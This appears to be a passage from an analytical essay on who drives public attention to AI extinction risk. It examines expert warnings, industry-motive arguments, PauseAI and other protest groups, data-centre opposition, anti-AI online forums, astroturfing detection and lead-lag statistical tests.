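A bigger limitation is that Bruinsma and colleagues compared elites only with one another. They had no category for ordinary citizens, who seldom get an opinion piece into a leading newspaper. A Swedish protest movement against AI could have grown throughout 2023, but it would have appeared in these data only if one of its leaders had written for a newspaper. The study supports the claim that academics led politicians in the printed debate, but it can't show that academics led the public.

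Editors and reporters choose which academics to publish or quote, and their choices can be narrow. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a study from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, counted how often 114 major news outlets mentioned leading AI academics between 1980 and September 2019. It covered the 150 most cited in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The top ten received 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the academics had none.

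An academic's citation count had no clear relation to how often the news mentioned them. The best predictor was ties to industry. The 16% of academics with such ties received 65% of the mentions. One reason may be that companies have large press offices, but companies also hire academics who are already well known, so the fame may come first. A British technology journalist gave the researchers a simpler reason for the concentration, saying that once reporters find someone who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long".

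These figures cover all news about AI and end before the surge of 2023, so the pattern for extinction warnings could differ. But if journalists keep returning to the same few people, newsrooms help decide which experts can drive attention. Nielsen (2024), the institute's director, says that industry sources tend to lead coverage of AI and that reporters often take claims about what the technology might do at face value.

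### Experts respond to events too

Expert warnings may themselves be reactions to a new product. A study shows such a reaction among people who had been discussing AI risk for years on LessWrong, an online forum founded by Yudkowsky and long a centre of that discussion. The researchers took 884 posts about AI risk from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. They wrote example sentences for abstract dangers, such as a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal, and for tangible ones, such as criminals using existing systems to write malware. Software then measured which examples each post resembled more. In a check of 40 posts, it matched the researchers' agreed judgement 85% of the time.

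The share of posts closer to the tangible examples rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% after it. GPT-4's release had a smaller effect in the same direction. News coverage shifted similarly, as much of the added language of danger that Ryazanov and colleagues found was about fraud and other abuse of the new tools. ChatGPT's release seems to have been a common cause that pushed both specialists and newspapers towards the same subject. Its release doesn't explain as easily why the most prominent statement that spring was about extinction.

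The comparison is confounded because the open letters also appeared in the year after ChatGPT's release and may have changed what people posted. The percentages also describe only the mix of subjects, so they can't show whether specialists discussed AI risk more than before.

The people who signed the pause letter were concerned about more than ChatGPT, and many signed because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to take notice. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, wrote to 143 of the early signatories and received 37 responses. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents' worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration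 of power, but the public heard mainly from a few well-known signatories, such as Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute. Social amplification made some parts of the message louder while others disappeared.

The 37 who replied may not be typical. Struckman and Kupiec also report that the institute had gathered hundreds of signatures weeks before it published the letter. GPT-4 came out only eight days before the letter, so if that report is right, the campaign began before GPT-4's release. That release therefore can't be the whole reason for the letter, although ChatGPT's could be.

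Experts also don't always get the attention they want. In the seven months after ChatGPT's release, 15,291 users of X who described themselves as scientists, researchers or professors posted 50,487 times about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Researchers found 36,315 replies, or fewer than one per post. Most of the posts probably weren't warnings, but the low numbers suggest that much of what experts say gets no response. Even if experts drive attention, that doesn't explain why only a handful of their statements set off a surge.

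### Is extinction talk an industry strategy?

Some critics agree that attention to extinction risk spreads from the top down, but think AI companies created it to protect their business. In this version of expert-led diffusion, the experts have a commercial motive. AlgorithmWatch compares the companies with the tobacco industry, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. In this account, AI executives instead draw attention to harms that haven't happened yet. Some of them called for a pause in March 2023 but did not pause their own work.

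*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists ways in which AI companies are said to benefit from warnings of extinction: the warnings make their products look powerful, give executives influence over the rules, let companies call for regulation of future systems while avoiding it for the ones they sell now, and draw attention away from awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. Academics who give such warnings in good faith could be helping the companies.

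*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the reasoning as a series of premises:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy, in which they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.
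5. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

Critics conclude that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. To argue that this is a strategy, they must also claim that companies promote such talk because it distracts.

Investment did rise along with the warnings. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Torben Swoboda and coauthors reply that ChatGPT can explain both the funding and the warnings, and for most of the money that is the more likely explanation. The warnings may still have had a smaller effect, since an investor might well be impressed to hear that a product could lead to something powerful enough to end the world. A fairer test would check whether funding rises after prominent warnings in months without a major release.

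Swoboda and his co-authors accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but attribute this to the money and power that executives already had. Tobacco and energy executives dominated such debates too, usually by playing risks down. They find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. In 2024, for example, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to risks, which doesn't fit a strategy of spreading fear. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One governor's choices are weak evidence about politicians in general, though, and the British summit of 2023 is a counterexample. Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the reply also has an interested party among its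 authors.

The premise about motive is the hardest to support. Even AlgorithmWatch thinks it more likely that AI executives noticed how well the message worked and used it than that they met in secret. Wiener and Good warned about uncontrollable machines decades before any AI company could profit from the idea. The industry also didn't agree on the message. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that matches people at most tasks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were closer to hysterical than valid. If companies were trying to fill the news with extinction, they had limited success. In a sample of news from 27 countries, existential risks ranked fifth of six kinds of AI risk, ahead of only environmental ones.

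Despite these objections, a more modest version of the argument is still plausible, which is that companies may have gained from attention that others had started. When von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, she went on within seconds to praise voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. If companies did gain, that would matter a good deal for regulation, but it wouldn't mean they caused the surge.

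### What happens when people hear a warning

Several studies have shown people a warning and measured whether their views changed. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of such risks, surveyed 350 Americans before and after they read or watched one of seven news items, with 50 people per item. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Awareness of AI as a possible cause rose in 52% of those who saw an item from *The Economist* and about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Yudkowsky's *Time* article raised the average estimate of the risk by 11 percentage points. Another *Time* article, which the Observatory's director co-wrote with Yampolskiy, raised it by about four points.

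The Observatory reported no control group, and participants who answer the same questions before and after reading an alarming article can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. Hoes and Gilardi had a control group that saw no headlines. In their first experiment, five headlines about catastrophe, each with a short introduction, raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In their third experiment, the increase was 0.25. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points and no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests. Warnings do seem to change people's minds, but the effect of a few headlines is small.

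A longer encounter had a larger effect on some people. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then answered questions and counterarguments for three-quarters of an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

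| Familiarity beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This fits Zaller's model, which predicts that people who know more about a subject are harder to persuade. But the experts' figure rests on two people who lowered their estimates, so it may mean nothing. The audience was also far from typical. Its median estimate was around 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey. The study had no control group, and Soares was one of its two authors.

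Even a perfect experiment of this kind wouldn't show who starts a surge. In Zaller's terms, the researchers make sure that everyone receives the message and then measure how many accept it. During a surge, the biggest change is in how many people receive it. Suppose that a warning raises concern by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale in everyone who hears it. If 2% of adults hear it, the national average rises by 0.03 points, which no poll would detect. If 60% hear it, the average rises by 0.9. The warning is equally persuasive in both cases, so the difference comes from whatever carried it to 60% of adults, which could be the expert's fame, an editor, a recommendation algorithm, a campaign or a new product that had already made people curious.

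These studies also didn't test whether the warning has to come from an expert. To test this, researchers could give everyone the same text and attribute it at random to a Nobel laureate, a company head or a local campaigner. They could then record who searches for more information or shares the text, since a surge in attention consists of these actions rather than questionnaire answers.

The Observatory's data do show one sign of a real surge. The share of participants who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any news item rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, an increase of 78% (the Observatory mistakenly reported 178%). The Observatory suggested that coverage of ChatGPT was responsible, but the pause letter had also appeared between the two surveys.

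## What an independent public movement is, and whether AI risk has one

People now campaign against AI in the streets, in town halls and online, though much of this campaigning has little to do with extinction or loss of control. Whether a campaign group is an independent public movement depends on who started it, who funds it, who wrote its message and who makes its decisions. The more of these roles are held by experts or companies involved in the debate, the less independent the group is.

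### Four tests of independence

A group's founders are usually easy to identify. Its funding is harder to trace, because donors can give through foundations and a small group may publish no accounts. Its message is independent if members arrived at their complaint themselves rather than taking it from an expert's book or a company's briefing. Who controls the group's decisions matters most when members and backers want different things, so one test is whether members could hold a protest that a large donor wanted cancelled.

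A company could fund a group that local residents founded, and a group with its own money could repeat a professor's argument word for word. The tests also don't show whether a group is right or democratic, or whether its members are sincere. A group with a domineering leader is still independent if nobody outside the group controls that leader.

In this table, "yes" means independent of the experts and companies concerned:

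| Group | Origin | Money | Message | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | yes | unclear | mostly no | yes |
| Stop AI | yes | unclear | mostly no | yes |
| Local opposition to data centres | yes | probably | yes | yes |
| Online anti-AI communities | yes | yes, as they cost little | yes | nobody decides for the group |

Campaigns about extinction do badly on the message test because people can't see the danger for themselves, not because of manipulation. A woman who lives beside a data centre can hear it hum and read her electricity bill, but she can't observe an AI system escaping human control. If she fears that, she learned of it from someone else, and the idea nearly always originates with specialists. Campaigners against the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer relied on scientists in the same way. A movement that gets its message from experts can still be genuine, but its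 existence doesn't show that the public discovered the danger without them.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 on Discord, a chat platform, and volunteers then founded groups in other countries. No AI company or famous researcher set up PauseAI. It calls for a binding treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI.

PauseAI's financial independence is harder to assess. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 fundraising appeal by da Rui and Fournes, puts the group's total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, for work in more than 15 countries. PauseAI had enough money to last until October 2026. The appeal doesn't name the main donors, but it is addressed to people who already work on or fund AI safety. If they provide most of the money, PauseAI depends on the same field that produces the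 expert warnings.

The answer also differs between countries. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. The international organisation had paid for all of it, but could promise money only until the end of June 2026. An early appeal to individuals raised about £5,000. The French group comes closer to passing the money test, because it has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff. PauseAI US is a separate organisation.

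PauseAI openly takes much of its message from experts. Da Rui and Fournes describe a division of labour in which researchers such as Hinton and Bengio supply credibility, policy organisations draft proposals, and PauseAI organises citizens to demand them. The German group published a statement signed by 152 professors. The demand for a pause also resembles the one in the March 2023 open letter.

PauseAI makes its own decisions, but its central organisation makes many of the important ones. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, reports to a board and leads a small team that replaced a leadership group of about twenty. National groups choose most of their own activities, but they may not contradict a set of shared documents, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. Important press requests go to PauseAI's communications director. Fournes worked in deep learning,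 the technique behind modern AI, for about ten years, so experts and campaigners overlap here too.

Stop AI is a smaller activist group that wants to prevent superintelligence, so its message also draws heavily on specialists' ideas. Its funding sources are unclear. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist whom reports described as a senior member of Stop AI. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. The incident shows a limit of the decisions test, because a group free of outside control can still have little control over its own members.

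### How many people protest

A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023. Two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office that year, as Foot reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). In early 2025, the British group's largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50 people.

On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026). A climate-group volunteer who attended wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026). PauseAI's figure is more believable because organisers have little reason to undercount their own march.

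Turnout didn't rise steadily after that. In July, a San Francisco march drew a crowd that Sloan (2026) estimated in the low hundreds. On 17 September, nine days after Coxon's post, about two dozen people gathered outside a software conference in the same city (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). A nationwide protest in October included a rally at OpenAI's headquarters (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026).

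PauseAI UK's march in London on 21 November drew about 1,000 people, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. The latest large protest, on 5 December, brought hundreds to Downing Street, as Mills reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). Extinction Rebellion organised the December protest with Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns on AI's present harms.

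PauseAI UK said in 2026 that its protests had been doubling in size "very roughly" every seven months. For any two protests:

doubling time = months between them × log 2 ÷ log (later attendance ÷ earlier attendance)

Attendance at protests in London rose from 300 in February 2026 to 1,000 in November, 8.7 months later, which means it doubled every five months. If it had doubled every seven months, about 710 people would have marched in November. The growth rate depends heavily on which protests one compares. Starting with the two people who protested in 2023 and ending in February 2026 gives a doubling time of about four months, while starting in February and ending with the San Francisco rally in September would show a collapse in attendance.

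PauseAI UK has imagined a march of a million people after an AI disaster. Even if attendance kept doubling every seven months, it wouldn't grow from 1,000 to a million until autumn 2032, so the organisers are counting on a sudden jump. There was a small jump in support in September 2026, when tens of thousands of people signed up within days, according to Foot. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, credited Coxon's warning with making the message "click". If he is right, an expert prompted most of that month's recruitment to a movement that no expert founded. Far fewer people marched in November than had signed up, since even 20,000 new supporters would be twenty times the turnout.

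### Opposition to data centres

Many more groups have formed to oppose data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were fighting such projects, more than double the number at the start of the year. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

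The sums are less informative than they look, because they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones and one very large project can dominate them. Project Jupiter, a data centre planned for New Mexico, would cost $165 billion, more than either total. But the opposition is broad. In a Gallup poll in May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near their community.

These groups do well on all four tests. Residents usually start them, hold the meetings and decide what to ask for. They also write their own message, mostly about electricity prices, water, noise and the landscape. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with over 1,800 signatures stopped a project.

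One way to tell whether someone who opposes a data centre over electricity prices belongs to a movement about AI risk is to ask what would satisfy her. Suppose the company offers to pay for its own power supply, protect everyone from higher bills and build ten miles further away. If she then stops objecting, her dispute was about a building, and she would probably have fought an aluminium smelter just as hard. If she still objects because she doesn't want anyone to train more powerful AI, she belongs to the movement. Many people will be somewhere in between, perhaps annoyed about the bill and also uneasy about what the computers are for.

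One reason to count her anyway is that advanced AI needs data centres, so blocking enough of them could slow its development whatever the residents' motives. Another is that a broad coalition can connect distant dangers to local ones. Cathy Rogers, a consultant to the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that the climate movement benefited from variety, with some groups trying to change how everyone thinks and others pushing for specific changes. But Rogers said this worked because climate groups shared an overall goal, to slow and reverse warming. A resident who wants a data centre built in the next county instead and a campaigner who wants a global treaty have no such common goal.

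Treating the residents as a separate movement gives a clearer measure of attention to AI risk. Their anger can make people more receptive to warnings about AI and get AI into the local paper. But most of the 800 groups haven't expressed alarm about extinction, so counting them all as evidence of public alarm about it would be misleading.

Most organised challenges to AI respond to harm that people can point to. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. The challengers included affected individuals, public-interest groups, organised workers and sometimes regulators. They objected to a system's decisions, design or environmental effects, to where an organisation used it, or to the organisation's practices. Their success depended partly on how tangible the harm was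 and how easily people could attribute it to someone.

Loss of control isn't one of those five targets, partly because of how the cases were selected. Pi and colleagues drew on news reports, earlier studies and a database of AI incidents, which records only things that have already happened. Their examples also show that the public and insiders don't always act separately. British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had set their exam grades, while Google employees protested until the company ended its work on Project Maven, a military AI programme.

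### Anti-AI communities online

The discussion site Reddit has forums that exist mainly to oppose AI. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 931,640 posts from 25 forums, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026. Fifteen of the forums opposed AI, four supported it, two hosted arguments between the sides, and four were large forums about AI in general.

Usable monthly posts in the 21 communities that took sides on AI or debated it grew about 38-fold, from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. The largest anti-AI forum received 47,035 posts in its first 15 months. This growth, without any obvious organiser, looks like independent public interest. The growth also followed new products. Posts rose 141% around March 2025, when OpenAI released an image generator that people used to imitate the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli.

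Most of these forums seem to be about art, low-quality AI content and the people who make it. Only one of the 15 anti-AI communities, AIDangers, mentions danger in its name, and it contributed 3.4% of their posts. The researchers didn't sort posts by type of risk, so the forums may contain more discussion of extinction than their names suggest.

Zhang and colleagues also found 3,312 posts in which users discussed a concrete action or tool against AI. Only two named PauseAI, while 465 named Nightshade, a program that alters images so that they damage the AI models trained on them. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the search, which began with a list of keywords, caught nearly all posts about altering images but missed most actions that didn't involve a named tool, which could easily include marches. Even so, Nightshade is the kind of tool one would expect from artists defending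 their work.

Much of the hostility in these forums is between users. The researchers used a language model, which they had checked against human judgements, to identify toxic posts, meaning those rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. It classed 30.0% of posts in the 21 communities as toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general forums. In communities that supported AI, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who opposed it, and in communities that opposed AI, 46.5% attacked its supporters. Toxic posts in the general forums mostly attacked AI systems and companies.

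Pi and colleagues excluded general online discussion from their cases because it makes no specific demand of anyone in particular. The same rule makes sense here, because the forums are independent but mostly aren't yet organised action. They could still supply members to a movement, and they show that hostility to AI can grow quickly without help from prominent experts.

### Which harms move people to act

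Residents may have organised in such numbers because people are more willing to act against a local nuisance than against the end of the world. Social Change Lab tested this in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act on them.

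Environmental harms scored highest on the trial's index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction, the lowest, 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the index probably measures harms relative to one another. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the trial measured at least some behaviour as well as intentions.

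The result fits the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which extinction also came last, in every demographic group. Both studies came before September 2026, and the news can change what people care about. The trial's researchers noticed that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week when Grok, the chatbot of Musk's AI company, was in the headlines for creating sexual images of real people. Extinction might have scored higher in a similar trial in the week after Coxon's post.

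The 300 marchers at the London protest of February 2026 can't fairly be compared with the 1,800 signatures against one data centre in Pennsylvania, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching. A better test of whether turnout follows the same pattern would compare petition signatures for both causes, or attendance at meetings for both.

PauseAI has adapted its campaigns somewhat. In 2026 it ran one called "AI is not just coming for your job", which used worries about work to start conversations about catastrophe. The trial gives this some support, since job losses scored four times as high as extinction, but it doesn't show whether people drawn in by worries about their jobs go on to care about extinction.

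### The dispute over building a mass movement

Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously think that nobody should try to build a mass movement about it. Leicht made this case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. His main objection is that useful AI policy keeps changing. If campaigners had united behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, their demand would soon have become unworkable, and members tend to see a change of goal as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but there is no such figure for the risk of extinction.

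Leicht also expects other causes to take over, because complicated arguments about loss of control won't draw large crowds. Organisers would need people who are angry about jobs, inequality or technology companies, and those people would soon outnumber the rest. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, made a similar prediction to Transformer. He gave the example of data centres' water use, where the two sides already disagree about the facts.

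Da Rui and Fournes think political pressure is missing. They recall that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They argue that an expert briefing can persuade a politician like her without giving her a reason to use political capital. Voters who write letters and remember the subject at the next election would give her that reason. This is plausible, but the example is weak evidence, because a politician who doesn't want to act can always ask for more public support.

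PauseAI has also tried to prevent the takeover that Leicht predicts. It keeps to a single demand, bans illegal activity, avoids alliances with anyone it expects to encourage violence, and can withdraw its name from a group that changes the message. Da Rui and Fournes say they would back a better policy than a pause if one appeared, but also that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". That second point is close to Leicht's objection. If PauseAI did change its demand, its control over the name wouldn't make thousands of supporters accept the new one.

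Some evidence supports Leicht's worry about other causes. In a comment on the appeal, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. At the London march of February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug had equal numbers. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage among the group's reasons for marching again in December, but does not list extinction.

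The people at that February march wanted quite different things. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, is otherwise enthusiastic about AI, and considers worries about its water use "dumb". The Extinction Rebellion volunteer came as a mother and a creative worker. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Fournes told the crowd they had all nonetheless reached the same conclusion, to slow down. PauseAI also says that people who came because of present harms arrived at the demand for a pause by themselves in an assembly after the march, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. By the end of the year, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug were leading marches two weeks apart, both from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, though the reason may have been scheduling rather than a split.

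Leicht also worries that careless or extreme protesters could discredit researchers who have nothing to do with them. But Social Change Lab found that Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, was unpopular but made home insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups made progress. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates in this way, but only when the public can tell the two apart. He doubts that it could in AI safety, where few people know the field and the same donors may fund both. He prefers narrow groups with their own members and interests, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

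### Astroturfing and how to detect it

Leicht also thinks that building a movement could make real public support look fake. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He believes they did so partly because the opposition seemed to come from ordinary voters. If donors had spent the previous year setting up groups to produce phone calls, supporters of the ban could have dismissed all the callers, including those who would have called anyway. He says PauseAI took part in the opposition but contributed too little to matter.

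To detect astroturfing, investigators can use company records and tax filings to check whether groups that seem unconnected share donors, staff or an address. They can also search letters and posts for identical passages, and look for accounts that post at the same time.

Posting in step is revealing because it rarely happens by chance. Suppose two strangers each share 20 posts a week at random times. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the expected number of times they post in the same minute is:

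20 × 20 ÷ 10,080 = 0.04 times a week

That is about once every 25 weeks, and they would share the same post in the same minute far less often. If two accounts do it five times in one week, someone is probably coordinating them. The calculation fails when big news breaks, because thousands of strangers may share one post within minutes. Researchers therefore need to compare suspicious accounts with ordinary users following the same events.

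In 2020 Franziska Keller and colleagues applied this idea to a secret campaign by South Korea's intelligence service before the 2012 presidential election. Unusually, they had a list of the accounts involved, which had come out in court. Signs of coordination distinguished those accounts from ordinary ones better than the characteristics of individual accounts did. In 2022 David Schoch and the same team examined all the campaigns in a database that Twitter had published. On average, 74% of the accounts in each campaign had posted or reposted the same content at nearly the same time as another account, which ordinary users hardly ever did.

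Coordination alone doesn't prove astroturfing, though, because astroturfing also requires concealment. PauseAI has a tool that lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute, and its French group estimates that it sent more than 1,000 messages in one campaign. Many probably arrived close together and made the same points, as a fake campaign's would, but real people chose to send them for an organisation that gives its name. An investigator therefore also has to establish who the senders are and whether anyone secretly paid them.

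### Charges against both sides

The suspicion that AI safety campaigns are artificial rests mainly on their funding. Leicht calls the push for a movement well funded and says that senior officials in the Trump administration watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss views they can trace to the field's major donors. PauseAI's total of under $600,000 in about three years doesn't look like much, but a campaign with little money can still be artificial, so a list of donors would be better evidence against the charge than a small total. At the San Francisco march, Sloan liked the marching band but wondered who had paid for it.

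Da Rui and Fournes report that parts of the industry portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign agents. Outsiders may well have helped some of the 800 groups, but local meetings in 49 states would be hard to fake because neighbours know one another.

Companies campaign too. In New Mexico, residents near the site of Project Jupiter received flyers in which a smiling woman promised investment and well-paid jobs. Such a flyer is ordinary advertising if its sponsor discloses who paid for it, but astroturfing if the sponsor passes it off as coming from neighbours.

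The largest sums are in election campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of American political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, over 160 times what PauseAI had spent by mid-2026. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, and it openly aims to elect candidates who support "the pro-AI agenda", as Transformer reported. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes Leading the Future. Both groups fail the money test. The donations were not secret, so on this evidence neither group counts as astroturfing. Either would if it paid people to pose as concerned citizens.

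## Testing who moves first

Researchers use lead-lag tests to find out whether experts or campaigners move before the public. These tests check whether changes in one series, such as the daily number of expert warnings, regularly come before changes in another, such as searches.

### The Granger test

The economist Clive Granger proposed the best-known lead-lag test in 1969. It measures whether past expert statements improve a forecast of public attention that already uses past public attention. The forecast includes past attention because surges last for days whether or not anyone comments on them, so an expert who speaks up halfway through one will seem to predict the rest of it.

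Let P be public attention, such as views of a Wikipedia article, and E expert attention, such as the number of warnings from a fixed list of researchers. With a week of history:

P on day t = c + a₁ × P(t−1) + … + a₇ × P(t−7) + b₁ × E(t−1) + … + b₇ × E(t−7) + error

If past expert statements add nothing to the forecast, all the b coefficients are zero. To test this, researchers fit the equation with and without the expert terms and compare the sums of squared errors (SSE), a measure of how far the forecasts miss:

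F = [(SSE without experts − SSE with experts) ÷ k] ÷ [SSE with experts ÷ (n − 2k − 1)]

Here n is the number of days and k is the number of past days (lags) in the equation. Suppose that over 200 days, adding seven lags of expert statements cuts the sum of squared errors from 1,000 to 900. F is then (100 ÷ 7) ÷ (900 ÷ 185), or 2.9. If the statements were useless for forecasting, F would exceed about 2.1 only 5% of the time, so the researcher would report that experts "Granger-cause" public attention. Swapping P and E tests the opposite direction, and both tests can be positive.

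Despite the name, a non-zero coefficient shows only that one series helps predict another. Suppose researchers post about a documentary a week before it airs, and viewers search for AI risk after watching it. The posts predict the searches, but people would have searched just as much without them.

A coefficient of zero doesn't rule out an effect either. The equation contains only earlier days, so it misses the effect of a warning that people read and look up on the same day. The coefficients also measure the average effect of a statement. If one expert post in 1,000 sets off a worldwide surge and the rest do nothing, the average effect may be too small to detect. Conversely, two series that both rise over the years can seem to predict each other when neither affects the other, so researchers usually remove the long-term trend first or analyse daily changes.

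### Several groups at once

Public attention to AI risk involves at least four groups: experts, campaigners, journalists and everyone else. A vector autoregression extends Granger's equation to all of them by giving each group its own equation, in which its attention today depends on the recent attention of every group, including itself. With four groups and seven lags, each equation has 29 coefficients, so the method needs long time series.

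Individual coefficients can mislead when influence passes through a chain. Suppose 10 extra expert statements lead to 5 extra news articles the next day, and these lead to 2 extra points of public attention the day after. The equation for public attention already includes news coverage, so its coefficients for experts are zero, even though experts started the chain. Researchers therefore calculate an impulse response, which traces a one-time increase in one group's attention through all the equations. If half of each day's extra public attention carries over to the next day, the total effect on public attention is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or 4 points.

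Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, used this method to find out whether American legislators lead the public or follow it. They collected 651,116 tweets that members of Congress posted in 2013 and 2014. They also collected tweets from 25,000 randomly chosen American users, 10,000 people who followed major news outlets (the "attentive public"), 10,000 supporters of each party and 36 media outlets. Software sorted the tweets into topics, from which the researchers kept 46 political issues, such as gun violence and student debt. They then estimated what would happen if a group that had ignored an issue gave it 10% of its attention for a single day. The table shows the approximate response in Congress, in percentage points added up over 15 days:

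| Group that pays more attention | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic supporters | 3 | 2 |
| Republican supporters | 2.5 | 3 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

The effects in the other direction were smaller. Republican supporters responded by 1.25 points when Republicans in Congress paid more attention to an issue, and by 0.75 points when Democrats in Congress did. Legislators therefore followed more than they led, and they followed committed supporters more than the general public. If the same holds for AI risk, a few thousand dedicated campaigners could matter more to politicians than a much larger number of mildly worried people.

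These figures measure influence per point of attention, not total influence. Ordinary users seldom post about politics, so their attention rarely rises by 10 points, while politicians make large shifts more often. AI experts could likewise have a small effect per statement and still account for most of the movement in public attention because they talk about the subject so much.

The choice of issues may also have favoured one side. The software derived its topics from legislators' tweets, so a subject that the public discussed and Congress ignored would not have become a topic. Barberá and colleagues repeated the analysis with topics drawn from everyone's tweets and reached similar conclusions. They say their results are descriptive, since an outside event could have moved both sides.

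Who leads also seems to depend on the issue. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* applied vector autoregression to traditional media, parties' social media accounts and politicians' own accounts in 2018 and 2019. Across four issues, no group led the others more than it followed them, except on the environment, where the parties' posts predicted news coverage better than the coverage predicted the posts. A result about immigration or health care is therefore weak evidence about who leads on AI.

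### When a model release comes first

Lead-lag tests are most likely to fail on AI risk when a model release is a common cause and experts react to it faster than the public does. Suppose a company releases a model on day 0, experts comment on day 1 and the public starts searching on day 3. In this invented example, the comments have no effect on the searches:

| Day | What happens | Expert comments | Extra searches |
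|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a company releases a model | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | experts comment | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | nothing new | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | the public searches | 0 | 20 |

If every release follows this pattern, then on any day:

extra searches = 2 × expert comments two days earlier

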